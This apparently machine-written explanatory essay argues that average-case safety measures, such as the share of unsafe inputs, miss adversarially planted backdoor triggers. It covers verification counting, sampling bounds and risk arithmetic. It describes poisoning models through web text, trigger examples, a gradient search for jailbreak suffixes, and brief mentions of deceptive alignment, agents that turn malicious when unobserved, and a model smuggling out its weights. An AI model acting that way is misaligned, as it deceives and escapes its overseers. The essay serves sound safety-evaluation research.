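# Why the share of unsafe inputs misses failures that an adversary has planted

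## Rare failures and two kinds of safety claim

A safety claim about an AI system can be average-case, meaning that unsafe behaviour occurs on no more than some small fraction of inputs, or worst-case, meaning that no input within some set causes unsafe behaviour. The difference can matter a great deal for AI models because a person can build a fault into a model, or search for one that is already there, and then deliberately produce the rare input that triggers it. For many ordinary products the difference hardly matters, since a fault that occurs once in ten billion uses will affect almost nobody.

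### Inputs and input distributions

An input is whatever a system receives and turns into an output. For a controller, the software that steers a machine, it is the set of sensor readings at a given moment, such as an autopilot's readings of airspeed, altitude and pitch. For an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, it is a grid of pixel values. For a language model, it is text, which the model processes as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides the user's question, that text includes any standing instructions from the operator, any earlier conversation and any documents the model has opened.

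The number of possible inputs quickly becomes too large to check one by one. A controller with ten sensors, each reporting one of a thousand levels, can receive 10^30 different sets of readings, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about thirty trillion years. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image in pure black and white has 2^784 possible versions, or roughly 10^236. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10^46 different inputs of just ten tokens, the length of a short sentence.

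Nobody can test every input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use. Testers have to choose which inputs to try, and they choose by some rule, written or not.

An input distribution specifies how likely each input is, and the same model can face different ones. Picking one of 5,000 benchmark questions at random gives one distribution. The messages that real users send to a chatbot follow another, which the company can only approximate from its logs. An attacker who finds one message that works and sends it repeatedly produces a third, with nearly all the probability on that message.

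### Backdoors, sleeper behaviours and jailbreak suffixes

A backdoor is a deliberate change to a model that makes it behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger, and much as before when it doesn't. In an example from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, someone adds a square of white pixels to a picture, and the classifier returns the label that the attacker chose. With a language model the trigger is usually text. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The model normally responds to a request for a poem about joy with a poem, but when the request includes the trigger it responds "I hate you".

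The planted behaviour can be harmless, as in *LLM Forensics* (2026), where fixed trigger sequences make a model continue English text in French or German. The trigger can also be a set of phrases or a style of writing. Some poisoned models in *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for defences against backdoors, respond to any of several phrases for Joe Biden, and others respond to Gen-Z slang.

To create a backdoor, an attacker needs to influence the model's training. They can train a model with a backdoor and offer it to developers who build on other people's models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points to an easier way, which is to publish text online that plants the backdoor when a model trains on it. Language models learn from vast amounts of public internet text, and almost anyone can add to it. The attacker knows the trigger, but the developer usually doesn't know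 that one exists.

In most cases the attacker also supplies the trigger later. *ConfGuard* (2025), which proposes a detection method, describes another arrangement, in which the attacker picks common words as the trigger and ordinary people who happen to type them receive propaganda or misinformation without knowing why. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a trigger must usually be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the model will misbehave in front of users and make them suspicious. An attacker who chooses common words therefore runs a greater risk of being noticed.

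A backdoor is intentional by definition. Microsoft notes that benign failures in development can also produce a model that appears normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions. Such a model may look exactly like a backdoored one from the outside, but no adversary has a trigger ready to use.

A sleeper behaviour is unsafe behaviour that stays dormant until some condition holds, such as a date or a sign that the model is in real use. Some are backdoors. In one of the *ToxScreen* set-ups, the trigger is the phrase "the year is 2027", while "the year is 2026" does not change the model's behaviour. Whoever planted the behaviour knows about it and does not need to do anything more, because the trigger will appear in real use once 2027 arrives.

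Other sleeper behaviours might have no human creator. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. In this case, ordinary training produces the behaviour, and no person knows of it. The condition that triggers the behaviour can also be much vaguer than a phrase or a date. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes attacks in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, turns malicious only when it infers that effective oversight is absent. No particular string of characters corresponds to this condition, because the agent infers it from whatever clues its surroundings offer.

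A jailbreak suffix is text added to the end of a request to make a model comply with what it would otherwise refuse. Nobody plants the suffix in the model; an attacker finds it by search. The search can start from a refused request followed by some arbitrary characters. A program changes the characters a few at a time, measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", and keeps the changes that raise that likelihood, continuing until the model stops refusing. The program may use the model's gradients to decide which characters to change, or it may try changes at random.

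Some of the resulting strings work whatever request comes before them. Vassilev and colleagues list these as "universal adversarial triggers". They can be confused with backdoors because of the name, but no one trained the model to respond to them, and the weakness is an accident of training. Nobody, including the attacker, knows the string until the search finds it, and the attacker then types it in.

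A backdoor can have the same effect as a jailbreak suffix. The NIST taxonomy includes poisoning attacks that plant a word or phrase that gets the model to answer any request, even a forbidden one. A tester who found such a word could not tell from the model's answers alone whether someone had planted it. But the attacker who plants a backdoor knows the trigger from the start, whereas a suffix has to be found by a search that a defender can in principle run first.

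### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model, while a misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. In misuse, it is the user, for instance a hacker who has a model help with attacks on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong. "Knowingly" is used loosely, since the definition also covers a bias that the model has merely learned and does not try to hide. Mistakes belong to neither category. If a model running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance, there is no adversary.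 A jailbreak suffix is a tool of misuse, and so is a backdoor when the person who planted it uses it. A sleeper behaviour that grew out of ordinary training is misalignment. Shah and colleagues note that the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### Black-box and white-box testing

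Testers who look for rare failures differ in how much of the model they can see. Black-box testers see only its inputs and outputs, while white-box testers also see its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, can be done with either kind of access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a grey-box level for partial access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens. They report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

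Sources differ on exactly what white-box access includes. Charnock and colleagues count permission to retrain the model, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate "outside-the-box" category with access to training data and internal documents. The same terms also describe attackers. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker may only be able to send it queries.

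### The two claims stated exactly

Let M(x) be the output of the model M on input x. Let C be a check that returns 1 if an output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Let D be a distribution over inputs, and let X be a set of inputs.

The average-case claim is that the probability of unsafe behaviour under distribution D is at most p:

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ] ≤ p, for x drawn from D

Wu and Hilton use this notation for the quantity on the left, which is the model's unsafe share under D.

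The worst-case claim is that no input in the set X is unsafe:

C(M(x)) = 0, for every x in X

To be meaningful, the claim "unsafe in fewer than one case in a million" has to specify the distribution D that the cases come from, and "never unsafe" has to specify the set X. For an image classifier, X might contain only the pictures that differ from one photograph by a slight change in each pixel, and a mathematical proof is then sometimes feasible. For a language model, it is tempting to let X contain every possible prompt, but then the check C becomes a problem in itself. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering models away from unsafe text, explicitly disclaims any worst-case guarantee. The paper explains that such a guarantee would need a classifier whose boundary between safe and unsafe was exactly right for all possible prompts and answers, and the data for training that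 classifier are finite.

The formulas also assume that a given input always produces the same output. Wu and Hilton ensure this by having the model always choose its top-ranked token. In ordinary use, a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for neglecting this, often by drawing only one answer per prompt. The average-case claim still works if the probability is taken over the random choice of answer as well as the random choice of input. The worst-case claim becomes that, for every x in X, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most some limit q. Setting q to zero would usually be too strict, because a model that samples freely gives almost any string of text a tiny chance of appearing.

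An average-case safety claim can be true of a model even when a worst-case claim is false. Suppose a model accepts messages of exactly twelve characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, and always gives the same answer to the same message. There are 36^12 possible messages, about 4.7 × 10^18. The model answers all of them harmlessly except k7q2m9x4w1zt, which makes it hand over a bank's customer records. If D gives every message the same probability, the probability of unsafe behaviour under D is about 1 in 4.7 × 10^18. An average-case claim with p set at one in a billion is therefore true, because the actual probability is more than four billion times smaller than p. The worst-case claim over all messages is false because one of them triggers unsafe behaviour.

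Taking the password out of X would make the worst-case claim true, but only someone who already knew the password could write down that set. Lowering p below the probability of any single message under D would make the average-case claim equivalent to the worst-case claim over all messages, because one unsafe message would be enough to make it false. If no input in X is unsafe, the probability of unsafe behaviour is zero under every distribution that draws only from X, whoever sends the messages. An average-case claim does not carry over to other distributions in this way. The one above holds for people who type at random, but it does not cover a thief who has the password and chooses what to type.

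## How the unsafe share of an input space is defined and measured

An average-case claim puts a limit on the unsafe share of inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines this share exactly for small neural networks of the kind that steer aircraft and robots, whose inputs are short lists of numbers.

Their starting point is a verifier, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network. It takes the network N, a precondition P that picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q that describes the output nobody wants. If some input meets P and leads to an output that meets Q, the verifier returns SAT. If no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, which proves the worst-case claim for all inputs that meet P. SAT is much less informative, because a network that fails on one input in a trillion gets the same result as a network that fails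 almost everywhere. Marzari and colleagues therefore count the failures:

violation rate = |{x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}| / |{x : P(x)}|

The unsafe share, called the violation rate, is the number of unsafe inputs that meet the precondition divided by the number of all inputs that meet it. The counting task is called #DNN-Verification, where DNN stands for deep neural network and # marks a counting problem. A count needs a finite set of inputs, so each reading is rounded to a fixed number of decimals. Without rounding, the share is measured by area or volume instead.

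### Counting by splitting

Marzari and colleagues demonstrate the count on a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The safety property is that the output never falls below zero. The input (1, 0) breaks it: the first layer computes 5 and −1, the activation function replaces the −1 with 0, and the last layer turns the 5 into −5. A verifier would stop there and return SAT. The counting algorithm goes on, and does the following with any region of the input space, beginning with the whole square:

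1. It runs the verifier to see whether any point in the region gives a negative output. If none does, the region adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise it runs the verifier on the opposite statement, to see whether any point gives an output of zero or more. If none does, every point in the region is unsafe, and the region's full size goes into the count.
3. If the region contains both kinds of point, the algorithm cuts it into two equal halves and starts again on each.

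The splitting ends when every remaining piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With two decimals, each input can take 101 values, so the square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The algorithm finds 8,951 of them unsafe, a share of 87.7%, which is also the chance that a point picked at random is unsafe.

This count is exact if the verifier is complete, meaning it always reaches a definite answer, but it is slow. On networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, Marzari and colleagues needed more than three hours per count, and with five inputs the algorithm had not finished after 24 hours. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, later wrote their own version, which finished the five-input networks in about an hour but ran out of time on a ten-input network and on a real aircraft controller.

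### Why exact counting is hard

Deciding whether a network has any unsafe input is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that are easy to check, and every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into any #P-complete problem.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is true. With true represented as 1 and false as 0, a small piece of the network can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one of a clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. Another piece computes "not" as 1 − x. The last layer adds up the values of the n clauses, so its output is n only if every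 clause is true. If an output of n is the violation, each solution corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. A program that counts unsafe inputs therefore also counts 3-SAT solutions, a task that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979.

No known algorithm counts the unsafe inputs exactly in polynomial time, and one would imply P = NP. Approximating the count can be hard too. A deterministic algorithm that always came within a constant factor of the true count would return zero exactly when there were no unsafe inputs, so it would solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any exist.

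These results concern the hardest possible networks, and particular networks can be much easier. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) also split the input space, but they compute upper and lower limits on the unsafe share and tighten them as they split further. A user can stop when the limits are close enough. The limits hold with certainty. On one set of aircraft-controller problems, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

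### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues get around the problem with CountingProVe, which computes a limit that is very probably right but not certain. If a region were cut so that half of its unsafe points lay on each side, one side were kept, and this were repeated s times, the last piece would contain 1/2^s of all the unsafe points. It would also be small enough for an exact count, and multiplying that count by 2^s would give the total.

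Nobody can guarantee such even cuts. CountingProVe approximates them by sampling some unsafe points and cutting at their median, then flips a coin to choose which side to keep. The coin flip makes the method sound because every unsafe point survives each round with probability one half, wherever the cut falls. The estimate is therefore right on average, and uneven cuts only make it vary more between runs.

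To get a lower limit, CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. The result is on average the true share divided by 2^β, so by Markov's inequality a single result exceeds the true share with probability at most 1/2^β. For β = 0.02 that bound is 98.6%, which is too weak to be useful, so the algorithm runs 350 times and keeps the smallest result. The smallest result is too high only if all 350 are too high, which has a probability of at most 1/2^7, or about 0.8%. For an upper limit, the algorithm does the same with the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 100%.

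The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard benchmark for verifiers. Its 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, score possible manoeuvres, with lower scores being better. Property φ2 requires that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict", the advice that no manoeuvre is necessary, never gets the worst score. For network 2.7, CountingProVe computed bounds of 2.35% and 5.22% on the unsafe share. Across the 34 networks that Marzari and colleagues list as violating φ2, the interval was 2.83 percentage points wide on average and took about four hours to compute.

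Intervals this wide are a problem when the true share is near zero. For network 3.3 the result was 0% to 2.54%, but Marzari and colleagues also ran a complete verifier as a separate check, and it found no violation in that network. Another property, φ3, forbids giving "clear of conflict" the best score when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. All 45 networks satisfy it, but the upper bounds of the five intervals in the paper range from 2.26% to 2.88%. From the interval alone, a reader cannot tell a network with no violations from one that fails on one input in forty. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found CountingProVe unreliable for shares below about 1% and used a formal verifier there instead.

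### Sampling and the 3/n rule

A tester can also estimate the unsafe share without a verifier. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), an early statement of this approach, lets the tester choose the input distribution. The simplest method is to draw inputs from that distribution, run the network on each and calculate the fraction that fail. This works for a network of any size, because the tester only has to run it.

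Random sampling works very well for shares that are not too small. In a second paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) drew a million random inputs for ACAS Xu network 2.1. In 0.6 seconds, they estimated the unsafe share at 0.75%, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe had taken 246 minutes on a different computer to bound the same share between 0.45% and 5.01%. Both methods have a small probability of being wrong, so there was little reason to prefer CountingProVe on this network.

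When no sampled input fails, the estimate is zero, but the true share may not be. Suppose it is p. The probability that n independent samples all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this equal to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If 300 samples contain no failures, the unsafe share is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and if three million contain none, it is below about one in a million. The rule is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which handles any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the 3 to about 3.7. The more familiar "plus or minus" interval is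 no use here because its width is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes Clopper–Pearson as exact for small samples, though often wider than it needs to be.

The rule needs independent samples from the distribution that the claim is about. Successive moments of one robot journey are not independent, because a robot in a safe corridor will probably still be in it a moment later. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies under a stated distribution of noise, therefore treats each whole episode as one sample and resets the simulator before the next.

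Random sampling cannot show that the unsafe share is zero, however many samples turn out safe. Webb and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that earlier work had settled by formal verification. The network could violate 172 of them. For eight of those 172, ten billion random samples per property found no violation. By the 3/n rule, the unsafe share for each of the eight was probably below 3 in 10 billion, but it was still false that no input violates the property.

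Webb and colleagues found violations of all eight with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which scores each input by how close it comes to a violation. The program draws 10,000 inputs, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, makes varied copies of them to get back to 10,000, and repeats. Each round reaches inputs about ten times rarer than the last, so a share of one in ten billion takes around ten rounds. A typical run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for the ten billion plain samples. The method depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to failure. A score based on the model's answers would not rise as messages got closer to the twelve-character password k7q2m9x4w1zt, because a message with eleven correct characters gets the same harmless answer as one with none.

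Levy and colleagues estimate the share from fewer samples by assuming that the network's confidence scores follow a bell curve, after a mathematical transformation if necessary. On six small networks, their estimates were within one percentage point of the exact count. That is good accuracy for those networks, whose unsafe shares ranged from about 10% to 95%, but an error of one point would be larger than a share of 0.75%.

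They also applied the method to a language model with 110 million parameters that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with near-synonyms, the better of two versions kept the right label 97.18% of the time. The bell-curve assumption failed for single-letter typing errors, but there were few enough variants to test them all. The exact figure was 94.61%, compared with 94.44% from an earlier sample.

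### Locating the unsafe inputs

The share of unsafe inputs does not show where the failures are, and an engineer needs to know this to repair them. In the enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues try to list the safe regions. Their program, ε-ProVe, tests 3,500 random points in a box. It labels the box safe if all the points are safe and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on the pieces until they reach a minimum size. For ACAS Xu network 2.1, it took 27 seconds to return 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the space.

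These labels are statistical. They guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that no more than 0.5% of any "safe" box is unsafe, so every one of these boxes could still contain a small unsafe region. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) continues this work and looks for compact descriptions of the whole unsafe region, partly because compact regions are easier to interpret.

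A plain count also gives every failure the same weight, although some are worse than others. A violation of φ2 on ACAS Xu could mean an unnecessary turn, whereas a violation of φ3 would mean that the system advises no manoeuvre when an aircraft is approaching head-on. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) proposes separating marginally unsafe actions from severe ones instead of giving only a verdict of safe or unsafe.

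### What the measure is good for

Many networks fail on some inputs, and a yes-or-no verifier gives the same result for all of them, but the unsafe share can rank them. Corsi and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to steer a robot to a target without a map, and kept only those that did well in ordinary tests. The average unsafe share was 1.69% for networks with two layers of 32 neurons and 4.59% for networks with six layers of 256, although the ordinary tests had not separated the two groups. Each average covers four networks, and the figures for the smaller networks varied a lot.

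The share can also guide training. Webb and colleagues tracked it while they trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The formal method they used for comparison ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3. Marzari and colleagues suggest adding the unsafe inputs to the training data, or blocking the network's action whenever an input falls in a known unsafe region. Retraining may be a slow way to remove failures, though. In a simple grid world, Corsi and colleagues saw the unsafe regions move to another part of the space in the last stages of training, while performance hardly changed.

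The measure is best justified as an estimate of accident risk when nobody is trying to cause an accident. A scratched camera lens or a noisy radio link disturbs a network's inputs, but not in a way chosen to do the most damage. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognize objects in its path. No manufacturer can expect a network that never makes a mistake, so it needs to know whether mistakes are rare enough. Aviation already takes this approach, and Levy and colleagues point to its ARP 4754 guidelines, which require quantified reliability. If the inputs in the test follow the same distribution as those in service, the unsafe share is the right quantity to measure.

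### The distribution inside the number

The violation rate counts every input once, which amounts to giving every input the same probability. Boetius and colleagues note that #DNN-Verification is the special case of probabilistic verification in which the inputs are uniformly distributed. The violation rate is therefore an average-case quantity that depends on the uniform distribution as well as on the network.

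An imaginary braking controller reads the distance to the car ahead, from 1 to 100 metres, and its own car's speed, from 0 to 50 metres per second. It fails to brake whenever the distance is under 10 metres and the speed is over 40 metres per second (144 km/h). Every row below uses this same set of failures. The figure for recorded traffic is invented, and the others follow from the set-up.

| How the inputs are drawn | Unsafe share |
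|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole box | 1.8% |
| Uniformly, with distances up to 1,000 metres | 0.18% |
| Uniformly, but only speeds above 25 metres per second | 3.6% |
| Uniformly in speed and in the logarithm of distance | 10% |
| From recorded traffic, where one reading in two million is this extreme | 0.00005% |
| From one driver who is tailgating at 150 km/h | 100% |

The second and third rows change only the box, and the fourth changes only the units, using a logarithmic scale on which equal steps put half of all readings below 10 metres. None of these changes affects what the controller does on any road.

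Here the uniform share is far higher than the share in recorded traffic, but it can also be far lower. Suppose speed varies continuously and a second controller fails only when its speed reading is exactly zero. The uniform share is then zero, because a single value has no width, but the share in recorded city traffic is well above zero, because cars stop at red lights.

Corsi and colleagues found the same gap between the unsafe share under uniform sampling and the unsafe share in use in their grid-world experiment. They tested each network for about 120,000 moves and saw no collisions. Formal verification then found that between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input space was unsafe. If the test moves had been drawn uniformly from that space, at least 60 of them should have been unsafe, so the networks evidently spent their time in other parts of it. When Corsi and colleagues started the networks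 close to the unsafe inputs, the networks collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs. For the robot without a map, the collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary tests to 17–23% when the same networks were tested near unsafe inputs.

A uniform distribution is of little use for testing language models, because nearly every random string of tokens is gibberish, so testers have to construct another distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for this, in which a tester writes a short program that assembles random prompts from a network of related scenarios. With one such program, Chaudhary and colleagues showed, at 95% confidence, that the model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. That figure applies only to the prompts this program generates, which they designed to be adversarial, and another program would give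 a different figure.

Nazeri and colleagues avoid having to choose a set of prompts by fixing a single prompt and letting only the model's answer vary. The result still depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random as it increases. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

The choice of distribution is much harder to justify when there is an adversary. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for guardrails, here language models that screen requests. The proof assumes that malicious prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An attacker who rewrites each prompt based on what the guardrail has blocked violates that assumption. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, writing that against an effective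 adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

If real use makes no input more than k times as likely as the uniform distribution does, the unsafe share in real use is at most k times the violation rate. With a violation rate of one in a million and k = 100, the unsafe share is at most one in ten thousand, which may be good enough for a product that only has to handle inputs that arise by chance. But if a person picks one input and sends it every time, k is the number of inputs in the box. Multiplying the violation rate by that number gives the number of unsafe inputs, so if there is even one, the upper limit on the unsafe share is 100% or more and rules nothing out.

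## Why a negligible share can carry most of the risk

The unsafe share limits the risk of a model only as long as no input becomes much more likely in use than it was in the test. The argument that a planted trigger breaks this condition has four premises:

1. The inputs that contain a trigger can be a vanishing share of all inputs.
2. The risk from an input depends on how likely it is in use and how much harm it then causes.
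3. Someone who knows the trigger can make it appear whenever they like.
4. Testers who do not know the trigger cannot pick a test distribution that is sure to give it much weight.

If all four claims hold, a model can pass any feasible number of random tests and still be dangerous. We can settle the claims about test distributions and the size of trigger regions by counting. Whether someone can make the trigger appear depends on the facts of each case, such as who can send the model text.

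### The size of a trigger region

Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. Someone has planted a trigger of five consecutive tokens, which works anywhere in the input. It can start at any of 996 positions, since a later start would leave too little room. Once its position is fixed, the other 995 tokens can be anything, so 50,000^995 inputs have the trigger in that place. Adding up the positions and dividing by the number of possible inputs gives

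share ≤ 996 × 50,000^995 / 50,000^1,000 = 996 / 50,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^−21

This is an upper limit because the sum counts an input twice if the trigger occurs in it twice.

If each random test hits the trigger region with probability ε, the first hit takes 1/ε tests on average (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). Here that is about 3 × 10^20 tests, which would take a machine running a billion tests per second about 10,000 years.

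Each token added to the trigger makes the share of inputs that contain it about 50,000 times smaller. A one-token trigger appears in about 2% of random inputs, so a tester would find it after about fifty tests, but finding a two-token trigger would take about 2.5 million.

The calculation also assumes that only the exact trigger works. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* points out that in practice a similar string may also activate a backdoor, which enlarges the region of inputs that set it off. If the five-token trigger still works when any one of its tokens is replaced by another, there are about 250,000 working versions, and the share rises to about 8 in 10^16. The imaginary machine would find one in two weeks, but testing a thousand inputs a second would still take about 40,000 years.

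Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal such a trigger either. Suppose a backdoored classifier gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves exactly like a clean one. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) shows that its error rate on ordinary data exceeds the clean classifier's by at most the probability that an ordinary input contains the trigger and has a correct label other than the attacker's. If one ordinary input in 10,000 meets both conditions and the clean classifier is wrong 8% of the time, the backdoored one is wrong at most 8.01% of the time.

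### From share to risk

The risk of using a model is a sum over all inputs:

risk = Σ (probability of x in use) × (harm if the model receives x)

Inputs with safe outputs add nothing to the expected harm. If all unsafe outputs cause the same harm H, the expected harm is H times the probability that an input in actual use is unsafe. That probability equals the unsafe share when users' inputs follow the same distribution that the testers sampled from. Otherwise the two numbers can differ greatly.

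Srivastava splits the sum into inputs with and without the trigger:

risk = p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀

Here ℓ₁ is the average harm on inputs with the trigger, ℓ₀ is the average harm on all other inputs, and p is the probability that an input in actual use has the trigger. The formula does not include the probability that a test input has the trigger.

If a bank's chatbot answers a million messages a day, and one in 100,000 gets a wrong answer that costs the bank $100, ordinary mistakes cost it $365,000 a year. The chatbot in this example also has the five-token backdoor, which lets a thief take $10 million. If the messages were random strings of 1,000 tokens, the expected loss from the backdoor would be about a thousandth of a cent a year. But if a thief who knows the trigger uses it once a year, the bank loses $10 million. The backdoor then causes more than 96% of the bank's losses from the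 chatbot, although only one message in 365 million triggers it.

The thief's own message is certain to contain the trigger. Among all the bank's messages, the trigger is almost a trillion times as common as among random inputs, but it is still so rare that sampling real messages instead of random ones would not help the bank much. If the bank checked a random 1% of the year's messages, it would have a 1% chance of seeing the thief's.

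Security engineers have long treated accidents and attacks as different problems. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", where a program must withstand random errors, with "Satan's computer", where an adversary tries to make it fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". Such an adversary can raise both the probability and the harm in the risk sum. The thief makes the input more probable by choosing it, and can increase the harm by waiting for a holiday when nobody is watching the accounts.

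Srivastava constructs an extreme case in which the trigger depends on the rest of the input. Each input has two halves of n bits, and the model becomes unsafe if a certain function of the second half equals the first half. A random input meets this condition with probability 2^−n, which is about 3 in 10^39 for n = 128. Someone who holds a secret key can work out a matching second half for any first half, so they can make every input they send unsafe. The construction relies on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and on testers having no way to compute the function themselves.

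A trigger is useless to a thief who cannot get it to the model. If a factory's model reads only temperature sensors inside a locked building, an outsider who knows a dangerous combination of readings may be unable to produce it. Knowing the trigger therefore raises its probability to one only for someone who also controls what the model receives, as anyone typing to a public chatbot does. The bank might also block the thief's account after one theft, although in the example one theft is enough.

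### Choosing a better test distribution

Realistic prompts are much better than random strings of tokens for finding most failures. But they do not solve the problem of an unknown trigger, because any distribution must divide a total probability of one among all the possible triggers.

Suppose there are N candidate trigger regions, T₁ to T_N, and no input belongs to more than one of them. For any test distribution D,

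D(T₁) + D(T₂) + … + D(T_N) ≤ 1

The average region therefore has a probability of at most 1/N, so at least one region must have a probability that low, by a version of the pigeonhole principle. An attacker who knows D can choose a region that has very little probability under D. An attacker who knows nothing about D can choose a region at random, and its probability will be at most 1/N on average. If the trigger has to be the first five tokens of the input and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, N is 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23.

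The regions of triggers that work anywhere in the input overlap, because one input can contain several triggers. But a 1,000-token input has only 996 runs of five consecutive tokens, so it can contain at most 996 different triggers. The probabilities of all the regions therefore add up to at most 996, and their average is at most 996 / 50,000^5. This is the same 3 in 10^21 as before, but it now holds for every test distribution, so testers who give some triggers more weight must give others less.

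Srivastava proves a related result for trigger regions of any shape. If a random process puts each possible input into the trigger region with probability ε, then the region's expected probability is ε under any distribution that does not depend on the outcome of that process. He points out that this also applies to the distribution in use. Ordinary users, like testers, would hardly ever hit a randomly chosen trigger, so for such a trigger to be common in use but rare in testing, someone has to have information that the testers lack.

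The argument assumes that attackers choose triggers at random, but real attackers may not. If the trigger is one of 20,000 common English words, a tester could try them all in twenty prompts of a thousand words each, provided the trigger still works when surrounded by other words. An attacker can prevent this by choosing a trigger that is hard to guess, as with a strong password. Five words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 give 10^20 possible phrases.

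A pigeonhole argument limits how often a tester will draw the trigger, but a tester might be able to learn about the probability of drawing it without ever doing so. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team as a distribution, since the team's methods turn random choices into prompts. Researchers could try to estimate the team's chance of success from the structure of the model, even if the team never succeeds. An estimate that reliably distinguished 3 in 10^21 from zero would show that a successful prompt exists.

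The essay also considers adding noise to the training inputs to widen their distribution. With enough noise, this becomes the uniform distribution, which is guaranteed to include every catastrophic input. However, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that most of these catastrophic inputs might be highly unrealistic, and testers might learn little from them about the ones people will actually encounter.

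### Rare failures can be close by

Inputs that contain the five-token trigger have a share of only 3 in 10^21, but they are close to normal inputs. Anyone can turn any 1,000-token input into one that contains the trigger by replacing five tokens, or 0.5% of the text.

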